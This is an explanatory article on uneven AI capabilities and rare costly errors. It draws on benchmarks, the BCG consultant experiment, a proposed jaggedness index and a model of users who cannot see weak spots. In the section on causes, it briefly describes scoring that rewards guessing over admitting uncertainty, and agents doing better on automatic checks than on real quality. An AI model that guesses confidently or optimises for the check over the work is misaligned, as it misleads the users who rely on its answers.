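# Jagged capability profiles and rare severe errors in AI-performed work

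## What are jagged capability profiles and rare severe errors?

A jagged capability profile is a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that differs sharply from the human pattern, so artificial intelligence (AI) gets very different results on tasks that people find equally hard. Severe errors are a related but separate matter. An error is severe when the harm it causes is many times greater than the value of the task, and a system that does good work nearly all the time can still make one.

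GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, has a markedly uneven capability profile. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models 68 questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. To settle a question, a model had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, on a budget of $300. Astra settled two of them (3%), and the other four models settled none. Seventeen of the 68 have since been solved, according to Epoch AI (2026), the research group behind the test, which counts solutions with and without AI. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes a different test, in which researchers showed Astra a photograph of shelves in a law library and asked whether two more volumes would fit in a certain place. There was enough room if someone pushed the leaning books upright, but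 Astra answered on all three attempts that there was too little space, and so did leading models from Google and Anthropic.

The bookshelf question is one of 522 about everyday scenes that *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) put to 25 models and twenty people. The people got 93.1% right, and the best model, Astra, got 53.6%. The choice of questions explains part of the human score, because annotators wrote 3,466 questions and the set includes only those whose answer satisfied three successive reviewers. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* also excluded questions that needed calculation or expert knowledge, where models tend to be strong. The gap of nearly 40 points therefore applies to quick common-sense judgments about scenes, not to vision in general.

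Astra is a large language model, a program that learns from text by predicting the next word. Its predictions improve as it trains on more sentences. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) explains this with a toy model that learns to solve a sliding-tile puzzle by predicting the next move. Models of this kind now also handle images and video. An AI agent is a system, usually built around such a model, that uses tools to take actions such as editing files or changing a database. Unlike a wrong sentence, which does no harm until someone relies on it, a wrong action can take effect at once.

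*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "jagged" to a 2023 study in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants AI help and found that it improved some of their work and made other work worse. Tasks on which AI help improves the result lie inside the frontier, and tasks on which it makes the result worse lie outside. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already pointed out in 1988 that machines could outdo people at some demanding tasks while struggling with seemingly basic ones.

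### Uneven ability, inconsistency and severity

AI capabilities are uneven at every scale people have examined. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports model scores of between 60% and 90% on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. It also contrasts a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with a test of reading analog clocks, on which the best model was right 50.1% of the time and people 90.1%.

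Even within mathematics, it is hard to describe what models are good at. The mathematician Gowers (2026) took up the question in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* in August, days after OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented AI results on ten long-standing problems. Gowers called the results extraordinarily impressive but argued that models could not yet be better than all humans at every part of mathematics, because their speed would then have them producing far more results. He had no clear rule for what models do well. He rejected the suggestion that their strength is finding counterexamples, since they also find proofs of difficult statements. He expected his account to date quickly.

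Capability can also be uneven within a single job. In *Frontier models are surprisingly bad at jigsaw puzzles*, the screenwriter John August (2026) asked models to match photographed puzzle pieces. Claude Fable wrote an expert plan for turning the edge of each piece into a curve and comparing the curves, but then proposed many pairs that could not fit. This was one person's informal trial with the models available in July, but it shows why a good plan is weak evidence of good execution.

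Run-to-run consistency is how often a system gives the same outcome when given the same task again. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures it in *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of reading scientific images, by running each task three times. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, solved 103 of 161 tasks (64%) in all three runs. Models that solved similar numbers of tasks at least once differed widely in how many they solved all three times.

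A control experiment by Guo and colleagues gives an extreme case of inconsistency. They asked Astra the same 522 questions without the pictures. It got 67 right at least once in three attempts, but only four right all three times, because it was mostly guessing between two possible answers. A single run would have shown a few dozen correct answers, but not that most of them would change on the next try.

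The cost of an error depends on the system's exposure, which is the value outside the system that the error can damage, such as a contract, a court case or a database. Astra's mistake about the bookshelf cost nobody anything, but the same misjudgment of size and fit could be very expensive in a system that places loads with a crane. Suppose a firm does 1,000 tasks worth $100 each and fails on 100 of them. If every failure costs $50 to fix, the bill is $5,000. If 99 failures cost $50 each and one costs $1 million, the bill is $1,004,950, about ten times the value of all the work. A test that only marks answers right or wrong would give a score of 90% in both cases.

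### Two systems with the same average

Uneven ability and inconsistency are easy to confuse because they can produce the same score. Suppose system A succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while system B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. If both systems attempt each task in a large, varied batch once, both will score about 90%.

Both systems also have the same variance, which measures how far results spread around the mean (the ordinary average). Variance is the average of the squared distances from the mean. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, both systems have a mean of 0.9. Nine results in ten lie 0.1 from the mean and one in ten lies 0.9 from it, so the variance is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

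The law of total variance separates the two systems. Write X for the result, T for the task and E for an average:

Var(X) = E[Var(X | T)] + Var(E[X | T])

The term E[Var(X | T)] is the variance between repeated runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. The term Var(E[X | T]) is the variance of the success rate across tasks. For system A, every task has the same success rate, so the whole 0.09 comes from variance between repeated runs. For system B, repeated runs of a task always give the same result, so the whole 0.09 comes from the difference between tasks it can do and tasks it cannot.

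| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Variance between runs of one task | 0.09 | 0 |
| Variance between tasks | 0 | 0.09 |
| Success after one retry with a checker | 99% | 90% |
| Success after avoiding known bad tasks | 90% | 100% of the tasks attempted |

The two systems need different remedies. Suppose a checker spots every failure and sends the task back for one more attempt. System A fails twice in a row only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so its success rate rises to 99%. System B fails again on the same tasks, so the retry doesn't help. If the user instead has a list of the tasks on which each system does worst, they can give system B's bad tasks to a person and get perfect work from the system on the rest. The list doesn't help with system A, because every task carries the same risk. Both results are upper limits, because real checkers miss failures,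 repeated attempts are seldom independent, and nobody has a complete list of bad tasks.

Real systems combine the two patterns. The bookshelf question got the same wrong answer on every attempt, which resembles system B's pattern. More effort did not remove failures of that kind. Guo and colleagues tested models as agents that could crop and enlarge the pictures, and the best setup, which used Astra, correctly answered only 59.3% of the 388 visual questions they tried this way.

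The distinction also matters to a firm that specializes. If the firm picks one type of task at random and does it 100 times, it should expect an average of ten failures from either system. With system A it will usually see between seven and thirteen, while with system B it has a nine-in-ten chance of none and a one-in-ten chance of 100. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 3 failures for A and 30 for B. An average over all tasks and all firms would not show this difference.

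### A proposed index of jaggedness

Morris and colleagues, all of them at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to put a number on uneven ability in January 2026. They start from the human pattern, because people are uneven too and a model counts as jagged only where its peaks and valleys differ from ours. For each task *i* they take the model's score *x*, subtract the human mean *μ*, and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*. The result is the number of human standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average person, or the average expert if that is the chosen comparison. They then clip it at a limit *C*, for example 3, so that one vastly superhuman skill cannot swamp the rest:

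z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of these clipped scores over all *N* tasks, where z̄′ is their mean:

J = √[(1/N) Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)²]

A model that is equally far above or below people on every task gets an index of 0. The index therefore does not measure quality, since a uniformly poor model also gets 0.

Two tasks illustrate how the index is calculated. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the human mean was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, or 1.99 standard deviations above the mean. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model scored 41%, or 1.02 standard deviations below the mean. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between these standardized scores, here 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro had standardized scores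 of 2.29 in mathematics and 0.47 on the visual puzzles, for an index of 0.91. Its profile was smoother because it improved a little in mathematics and much more in visual reasoning.

Morris and colleagues present the two tasks only as an illustration of the method, not as a measurement of the models. The index depends heavily on the tests used. A perfect score of 15 on AIME is 2.50 standard deviations above the human mean, while a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 is only 1.57 above. A model with perfect scores on both would therefore get an index of about 0.47, as if it were weak in visual reasoning. The example is also dated, since Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series, in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

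The more basic limit is that the index takes one score per task, so it doesn't measure whether a model would repeat its result or how serious its failures are. Test scores also may not predict performance on actual jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work in November. None met the organization's standard for employees, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

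### Tails and selection

The tail of a distribution holds its rarest and largest values, which here are the largest errors or losses. A tail is light if it shrinks at least as fast as an exponential curve, and heavy if it shrinks more slowly. Under one simple exponential curve, a loss above 20 units is about 22,000 times rarer than a loss above 10. Under a heavy tail in which the chance of exceeding a loss falls with the square of its size, it is only four times rarer. When losses have a light tail, a firm's total comes from many ordinary mistakes, and past experience is a fair guide to the next year. When the tail is heavy, a single error can cost more than all the earlier ones combined, so a long record without disasters is much less reassuring. Only data on the costs of AI errors can settle which kind of tail they have.

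Selection is the process by which some organizations survive and grow while others shrink or close, which changes the mix of practices among them. If firms with a certain way of working lose customers or go bankrupt more often, that way of working becomes rarer, even if no manager intends this or compares it with another. For a firm with rare, very large losses, the decisive event is ruin, when accumulated losses exceed its capital. A firm can earn more than its rivals in most years, and more on average over all years, and still be ruined.

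Selection also needs differences between firms, and firms that use similar AI may not differ much. Guo and colleagues examined the visual questions that five or more models failed. For the median question, 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason, according to labels assigned by another AI model. If firms share such weaknesses, one kind of mistake could hurt many of them at once and leave none with an advantage.

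A firm that relies on AI may grow because its work is cheaper, faster and usually better, but it also runs a small risk of an error large enough to put it out of business. Can a firm whose work is good on average but sometimes very bad survive competition?

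## What did the experiment with 758 consultants find?

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the word "jagged", tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm. They made up about 7% of the firm's consultants who were not managers. The study was released as a working paper in September 2023, and the journal *Organization Science* published the final version in March 2026.

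The researchers randomly gave 385 of the consultants a set of product-development tasks and the other 373 a business case. Everyone first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to work without AI, with GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model at the time), or with GPT-4 after an overview of prompting (how to word instructions to a model). Because access to AI was random, a large difference between the groups is very likely due to AI. To encourage the consultants to try hard, BCG gave credit toward the annual bonus for honest effort, withheld it from the bottom 5% and told supervisors about the top 20%.

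### Eighteen tasks inside the frontier

The product-development group had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. This involved 18 tasks, such as proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into customer groups and drafting a press release. The researchers had first tested GPT-4 on the tasks to confirm that it could do them well from simple prompts. Three business students, who did not know which consultants had used AI, scored each answer from 1 to 10.

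Consultants without AI averaged 4.38 for quality, compared with 5.68 for those with GPT-4 alone and 5.86 for those with GPT-4 and the overview. They finished 82% of the tasks, while the two AI groups finished 91% and 93%. The AI groups reached the last task after 61 and 65 minutes, instead of 84. The published test statistics imply that a random consultant with GPT-4 alone would outscore a random consultant without AI about 93% of the time, and one who also had the overview would do so 98% of the time.

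The size of the gain depended on who marked the work. Business students gave marks about 30% higher to consultants who used GPT-4 and 34% higher to those who also had the overview. Design students with experience in footwear, who rated single shoe ideas for creativity, gave the AI groups scores only 12% and 14% higher. But when three of the design students marked all 18 tasks, they found a larger gain than the business students had. The estimate also changed between versions of the paper, from 40% higher quality in the working paper, which *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) quotes, to an average of 32% in the final version.

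### One case outside the frontier

The other 373 consultants had to tell the chief executive of a fictional company which of its brands had the most potential to grow. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer. The researchers worked with BCG to build the case, based it on the kind BCG uses in job interviews, and adjusted it over several rounds of testing. They wanted a problem that consultants would solve but GPT-4 would get wrong unless a person guided it.

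Without AI, 84% of the consultants recommended the right brand. The share was 71% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 and the overview. The two AI groups together were right 65% of the time, 19 percentage points below the group without AI. The abstract describes this as a 19% lower likelihood of a correct answer, but the relative drop was about 23%. The share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 16% to 35%.

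AI access also had a larger effect than the consultants' earlier performance. Those who had solved the baseline case were about 11 points more likely to solve the main one, while GPT-4 lowered the chance by 14 points, or by 25 with the overview. The AI groups again finished sooner, in 31 and 26 minutes compared with 38 without AI, so the work would have felt just as efficient to a consultant who was getting the answer wrong.

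The AI group that received the prompting overview did 11 points worse on this case than the AI group that did not, but this is weak evidence that the overview made people worse. The gap has a p-value of between 0.08 and 0.10, depending on the analysis. If the overview had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance in 8 to 10 of every 100 such experiments. The result is therefore significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level. The safer reading is that the overview did not visibly help on this case, although it did improve quality on the shoe tasks.

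The recommendations written with AI were also more convincing. BCG consultants and business students, who did not know the right answer, scored each one for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. The average score was 5.86 out of 10 without AI, 6.90 with GPT-4 and 7.33 with GPT-4 and the overview.

This advantage held even when the recommendations were wrong. Wrong recommendations written without AI averaged 5.33. After adjusting for the consultants' backgrounds and baseline scores, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that wrong recommendations scored 1.78 points higher when written with GPT-4 and 1.45 points higher when written with GPT-4 and the overview. That puts both at roughly 7, above the average of 5.95 for correct recommendations written without AI. A manager who judged by the quality of the argument would often have preferred a wrong answer written with AI to a right one written without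 it.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Only 105 consultants got the case wrong, and the percentages imply that 20 of them worked without AI. The true difference could be anywhere from close to zero to about three points. The comparison is also less clean than the others, because AI changed who got the case wrong. Some consultants who write well and would have found the right brand without AI probably chose a wrong one with it. That would affect an estimate of what AI does to a given person's writing, but the manager would still see a well-argued mistake.

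### Did AI make the consultants' results more alike?

If competition rewards consistent work as well as good work, the spread of results matters along with the average. The standard deviations are mixed.

| Standard deviation among consultants | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (1–10) | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed (percentage points) | 17 | 16 | 15 |
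| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last task | 14 | 25 | 21 |
| Brand case: coherence (1–10) | 2.20 | 2.34 | 1.62 |
| Brand case: minutes taken | 15 | 17 | 15 |

Quality on the shoe tasks varied more with AI, but the average was also higher. The standard deviation was 10% of the average without AI, 11% with GPT-4 and 9% with the overview, so the relative spread hardly changed. A consultant one standard deviation below the average with GPT-4 scored 5.07, higher than the 4.83 scored by a consultant one standard deviation above the average without AI. For a client worried about getting poor work, this improvement in the weaker results matters more than the wider spread.

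Working time on the shoe tasks varied much more with AI, perhaps because people used it in different ways or because the time limit made the slower consultants without AI stop at about the same time, or both. On the brand case, coherence varied slightly more with GPT-4 alone and less with GPT-4 and the overview. The spread in correctness gives no additional information, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no result depends only on its average and had to rise as the share of correct answers fell from 84% toward 50%.

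Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that consultants in the lower half on the baseline task improved by 31% with AI and those in the upper half by 11%, and suggests that AI can act as an equalizer. Some of that difference would probably have appeared without AI, because people who do badly once tend to score closer to the average the next time. The baseline was also a poor predictor, since a consultant who scored one point higher on it scored only 0.17 points higher on the shoe tasks. Comparing lower-half consultants with and without AI would be more convincing.

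All these figures compare different people. Each consultant did the main task only once, so the experiment did not measure how consistent results would be across repeated attempts. Every wrong recommendation scored zero, however much the mistake might have cost a real company.

### A break-even calculation

The results can still give a rough idea of how costly an error has to be before AI stops paying. Suppose AI saves a quarter of a task's value on 90% of tasks, which lie inside the frontier. On the other 10% it saves nothing and adds 19 percentage points to the chance of a wrong answer. Write *q* for the share of tasks outside the frontier, *s* for the saving, *d* for the added chance of error and *L* for the cost of a wrong answer, measured in tasks' worth of value. The average gain per task is

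(1 − q)s − qdL

and it reaches zero when

L = (1 − q)s / (qd) = (0.9 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.19) ≈ 11.8

AI therefore saves money on average if a wrong answer costs less than about 12 times the value of a task. For a firm that does 1,000 tasks worth $100 each, AI saves $22,500 and adds 19 wrong answers, so it breaks even if each wrong answer costs about $1,180.

The threshold depends heavily on the share of tasks outside the frontier, which nobody has measured. If the share is 1%, a wrong answer can do about 130 tasks' worth of damage before using AI becomes a net loss. If it is 30%, the limit is about three tasks' worth. With the original 10%, the threshold is 16 based on the error rate of the consultants who had only GPT-4, and nine based on the error rate of those who also had the overview.

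The calculation makes other simplifications. It treats the 25% saving in time on the shoe tasks as a saving in value and ignores the improvement in quality, which would raise the threshold if counted. It also ignores the time that consultants saved on the brand case, which would raise the threshold from about 12 to 13 if counted at the same rate. It assumes that the firm cannot tell which tasks lie outside the frontier and that nobody checks the work. A firm that could identify those tasks or check the work would do better than calculated.

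The most serious simplification is the assumption that every wrong answer costs the same. Suppose instead that one wrong answer in 1,000 costs 12,000 tasks' worth and the rest cost nothing. The average cost is still 12 tasks' worth, so using AI loses money overall. But with 19 extra errors per 1,000 tasks, a very costly one would occur only about once every 53,000 tasks. At 5,000 tasks a year, the firm would go more than ten years on average before such an error, and would see only savings until then.

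### How far the result applies

The 19-point loss comes from a single case that the researchers designed to produce it. The result shows that AI help can do serious harm on a task that looks like ordinary consulting work, but it doesn't show how common such tasks are. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge the single case as a limitation. They registered their design and main analysis in advance, but not the details of the tasks or the idea of a jagged frontier.

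The setting also matters. The consultants were early in their careers, and BCG judges work on its quality within an agreed deadline. Workers whose pay depends on speed might rely on AI differently. BCG also encouraged the consultants to use AI, and nearly 98% of those who had access used it at least once. Where use is optional, the people who choose AI may differ from those who don't.

The experiment did not test AI working alone. On the brand case, GPT-4 alone would probably have done worse than the consultants with access to it, since it got the case wrong when given the instructions and all the materials. About 65% of those consultants still reached the right answer, so many of them must have corrected it, guided it or worked around it. A firm that replaced its consultants with GPT-4 would have lost this protection against its errors.

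On other tasks, adding a person may help little. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, summarizes three randomized trials with doctors. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the most recent, from 2026, using AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone. Results for professionals using AI can therefore overstate or understate how well AI performs alone.

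The consultants also used an old model, the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023, and AI has become much better at business cases since then. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested models without human help on 615 questions from 238 business-school cases. The top models earned more than 87% of the available credit, and one family of models gained about 23 points in two years. Fewer than 7% of the questions were too hard for all the models. A current model might well solve the brand case. However, scores with partial credit don't show how often the final recommendation is wrong, and a model that is better overall may still have uneven abilities.

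### Later experiments with professionals

Experiments in law suggest that newer tools have brought more work inside the frontier. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave law students GPT-4 and found that they worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently. In a later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, advanced law students used either o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, or Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before it writes. Both tools significantly improved work quality. According to Michigan Law (2025), the gains appeared on four of the six tasks but not on drafting a contract. Work done with Vincent contained about as many invented facts or sources as work done without AI, and fewer than work done with o1-preview.

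AI also appears to have become more helpful in software development, although the evidence is less clear. METR (2026), a group that measures AI capabilities, had found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects with the AI tools of early 2025. In a new experiment that began in August 2025, ten of the same programmers were about 18% faster with AI, and 47 new recruits were about 4% faster. The uncertainty ranges of both estimates include no effect. Both estimates are probably too low, because 30% to 50% of the programmers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Not every profession can therefore count on the quarter saved in the break-even calculation. Where AI slows people down, it loses money even if it never causes an error.

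A task that AI cannot do alone can still be inside the frontier. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues trained 573 consultants to use ChatGPT on data-science problems that were beyond both the consultants' skills and ChatGPT's unaided ability. The assisted consultants did better than a control group on all three tasks, though not as well as expert data scientists. By contrast, people could already do the work in the brand case, and AI led some of them to wrong answers.

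People can also gain from AI on tasks that are new to them. *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of 26 to 31 percentage points among 673 German IT apprentices on tasks that went beyond their training. Gains tended to be larger on the tasks that apprentices did worst without AI. This is consistent with the brand case, which the consultants did well without AI, leaving them less room to improve and more room to do worse.

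The closest parallel to the consultant experiment's result is in *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026), in which 128 knowledge workers at an industrial company did three tasks with or without AI. All three went faster with AI. When people created new material or packaged existing knowledge for use, quality rose and results varied less, mainly because weaker performers improved. When they had to acquire knowledge, average quality fell and results varied more. The consultant experiment did not show such a clear link between average quality and variation.

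*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer trial, which followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months and gave two-thirds of them an AI drafting tool. Outside attorneys, who did not know which lawyers had used it, rated the assisted drafts 0.34 standard deviations better after 10 days and 0.38 better after 90. At the end, all the remaining lawyers reviewed a patent without AI. Among those with at least seven years of experience, lawyers who had used the tool did better than those who had not. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that junior lawyers who had used it showed no average gain, but had more high scores and more low ones.

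That last finding rests on very few people. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the full trial. A Korean summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), counts 24 juniors in the final review, seven of them without access to the tool. Google also had an interest in the result, since it supplied the tool, ran and paid for the study, and employed six of its seven authors, according to *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

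In medicine, AI has both helped and misled the same professionals. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions about cases first alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had the right answer and the model gave wrong advice, the physician kept the right answer only 65% of the time. Physicians resisted 92% of wrong advice when it had no supporting citation, but only 35% when it had one.

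## Why do AI systems fail on tasks that look alike, and are they becoming more dependable?

A model can solve one problem and fail another that is nearly identical. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give examples from Llama-2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. In a problem about soccer players swapping positions during a match, the model correctly worked out where one player ended up but got a very similar question about a teammate wrong. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed a short sum with negative numbers.

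Researchers have proposed several compatible causes for such failures, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Proposed causes

Training data covers some subjects far more densely than others. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, lists specialized technical writing, business file formats, minority languages and little-used software tools as areas where coverage is often thin. Two tasks can look alike to a person even if one resembles thousands of training examples and the other resembles none. Uneven coverage probably explains many failures, but Gans, an economist, assumes this rather than measuring it. A proper test would compare a model's errors with its training data, which the leading developers keep private.

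Training also improves some skills more than others. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks and adjusts it so that successful attempts become more likely. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming to this method, which suits those fields because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

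Tests of judgment fit this explanation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of METR's tests from November. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But these tasks may simply be harder than the programming tasks on which models do well.

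Better evidence comes from scoring programming work in two ways. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when scored on the overall quality of their work than when scored by an automatic check. This would be expected if training mainly improves whatever the check measures.

Automatic checks can't be the whole explanation, because results are uneven within programming too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how coding agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that these agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

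Scoring can also train a model to guess. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know," a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average. The model therefore scores best by always answering, and training on such scores favors confident answers over expressions of uncertainty. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, the same guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and the model scores better by saying "I don't know." With a penalty of *c* points, guessing raises the average score only if the chance of being right is above *c* / (1 + *c*).

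The arithmetic doesn't show how many real errors come from this cause, but there is evidence that overconfidence can change. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that earlier models often predicted success on tasks they then failed, while recent models' estimates were much closer to their actual success rates. Better training is the likely reason, but developers haven't disclosed enough to confirm it.

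The wording of a request also affects how well a model performs. A person understands "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as the same instruction, but to a model they are different inputs. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded tasks without changing their meaning, most leading models lost little accuracy on customer-service tasks, but several lost a lot on open-ended research questions. A customer-service agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading often leads to the same result. An agent that searches the web may start with a different search and move further from the answer at each step.

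Even identical requests can produce different results. With many models, a user can turn off most of the deliberate randomness in word choice, but small rounding differences remain, and these depend partly on how busy the servers are. If a rounding difference changes one word early in a long task, the agent may take a different path from there. This helps explain why results vary between runs, but not why a failure recurs on every attempt.

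### Why the failures surprise people

People usually decide where to use AI after seeing it do only a few things. Vafa and colleagues used an online survey to study how people make that judgment. Each person estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 sets of test problems in subjects such as law, business, mathematics and literature.

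Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, so the researchers increasingly chose pairs that were likely to change one. The changes followed a pattern, which the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict. Given one pair that changed an estimate and one that didn't, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the earlier answer was right. BERT also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). For example, it predicted that failing a basic question about colors would affect expectations for a complex chemistry question, while answering it correctly would make little difference.

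Such inferences work fairly well with people. Someone who can do multivariable calculus can almost certainly do single-variable calculus, which students learn first. With AI, the same inference can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who understands the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets no errors. A user who sees the second model do multivariable calculus may trust it with all three kinds of problem. If the three are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong.

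The researchers then compared people's expectations, as predicted by BERT, with the actual answers of eight models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. But for a very cautious user, who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure that it will be right, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

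That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the highest and lowest scores differ by only 0.013 and come from a sample of 500 pairs of questions. The score adjusts for how many mistakes each model makes, so GPT-4's low score means that its mistakes were slightly harder to foresee, not that it made more of them. The scores do suggest that people struggle to foresee any model's mistakes. They imply that people would have given each of the eight models, on average, about a 60% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong.

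In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, and kept expecting it after seeing evidence to the contrary. People also seem to predict AI behavior from human behavior. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf, and their predictions were much closer to the choices people made than to GPT-4o's.

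Using AI does not necessarily correct people's overestimates of how much time it saves. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted that simple tasks would take 43 seconds with AI, but they took 86. Without AI, people predicted 99 seconds and took 94. AI saved about eight seconds, when people had expected it to save almost a minute. Those who had used AI in the first part of the experiment were more likely to choose it again afterward and to believe that it saved time.

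The same habits can make people too cautious. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought a system was less accurate if it had made a mistake on an easy task than on a hard one. This would be a reasonable way to judge a human colleague, but an AI's mistake on an easy task is weaker evidence about how it will do on harder ones. A firm that sees such a mistake may therefore give up a tool that would have helped it.

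### A model of users who cannot see the weak spots

Gans built a mathematical model of this problem in January 2026. In it, users know how good an AI system is on average but not how good it is on the task in front of them. Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together, and the correct answer to each task is a number. The correct answer changes along the line according to Brownian motion, a random process in which the difference between the answers to two tasks has a variance equal to the distance between them.

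The AI system knows the correct answers only at scattered points, with an average of *λ* points per unit of length. Their positions are random. For a task *x* between two neighboring known points *a* and *b*, it draws a straight line between the two known answers and reads off an estimate. The expected squared error is

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

This is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. A user who relies on the AI gains 1 − σ²(x)/*q*, where *q* is the user's tolerance for error, which is small when mistakes are serious or hard to check. A user who does the task another way gains 0.

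The first result is that users meet the weak spots more often than the average gap suggests. Gans compares the AI system to a bridge whose supports are alternately 2 and 8 meters apart. The average span is 5 meters, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average length of the span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. The effect is larger when the known points are random. The average gap between points is then 1/*λ*, but the average gap around a user's task is 2/*λ*. The average error is therefore 1/(3*λ*), twice what a test with one question per gap would show.

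Users who cannot see the weak spots benefit from the AI, on average, only if *q* is more than 1/(3*λ*), and at exactly that threshold they gain nothing. If they could see the expected error for each task, they would use the AI only where it helped. Gans's formulas imply that, at the same threshold, they would then use it on about 61% of tasks and gain about a third as much as they would from perfect answers to everything. Knowing where a system works can therefore make it useful even when using it for every task would bring no gain. Gans adds that users can learn where it works from experience, but only slowly when tasks differ in many ways.

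In the model, a system can also improve without becoming less jagged. Doubling the number of known points halves the average error, but the standard deviation of the gaps still equals their average length. The largest gaps remain as large relative to a typical one. Spacing the existing points evenly, without adding more, would also halve the average error. Gans concludes that as systems improve, filling the remaining gaps becomes more valuable relative to adding knowledge everywhere.

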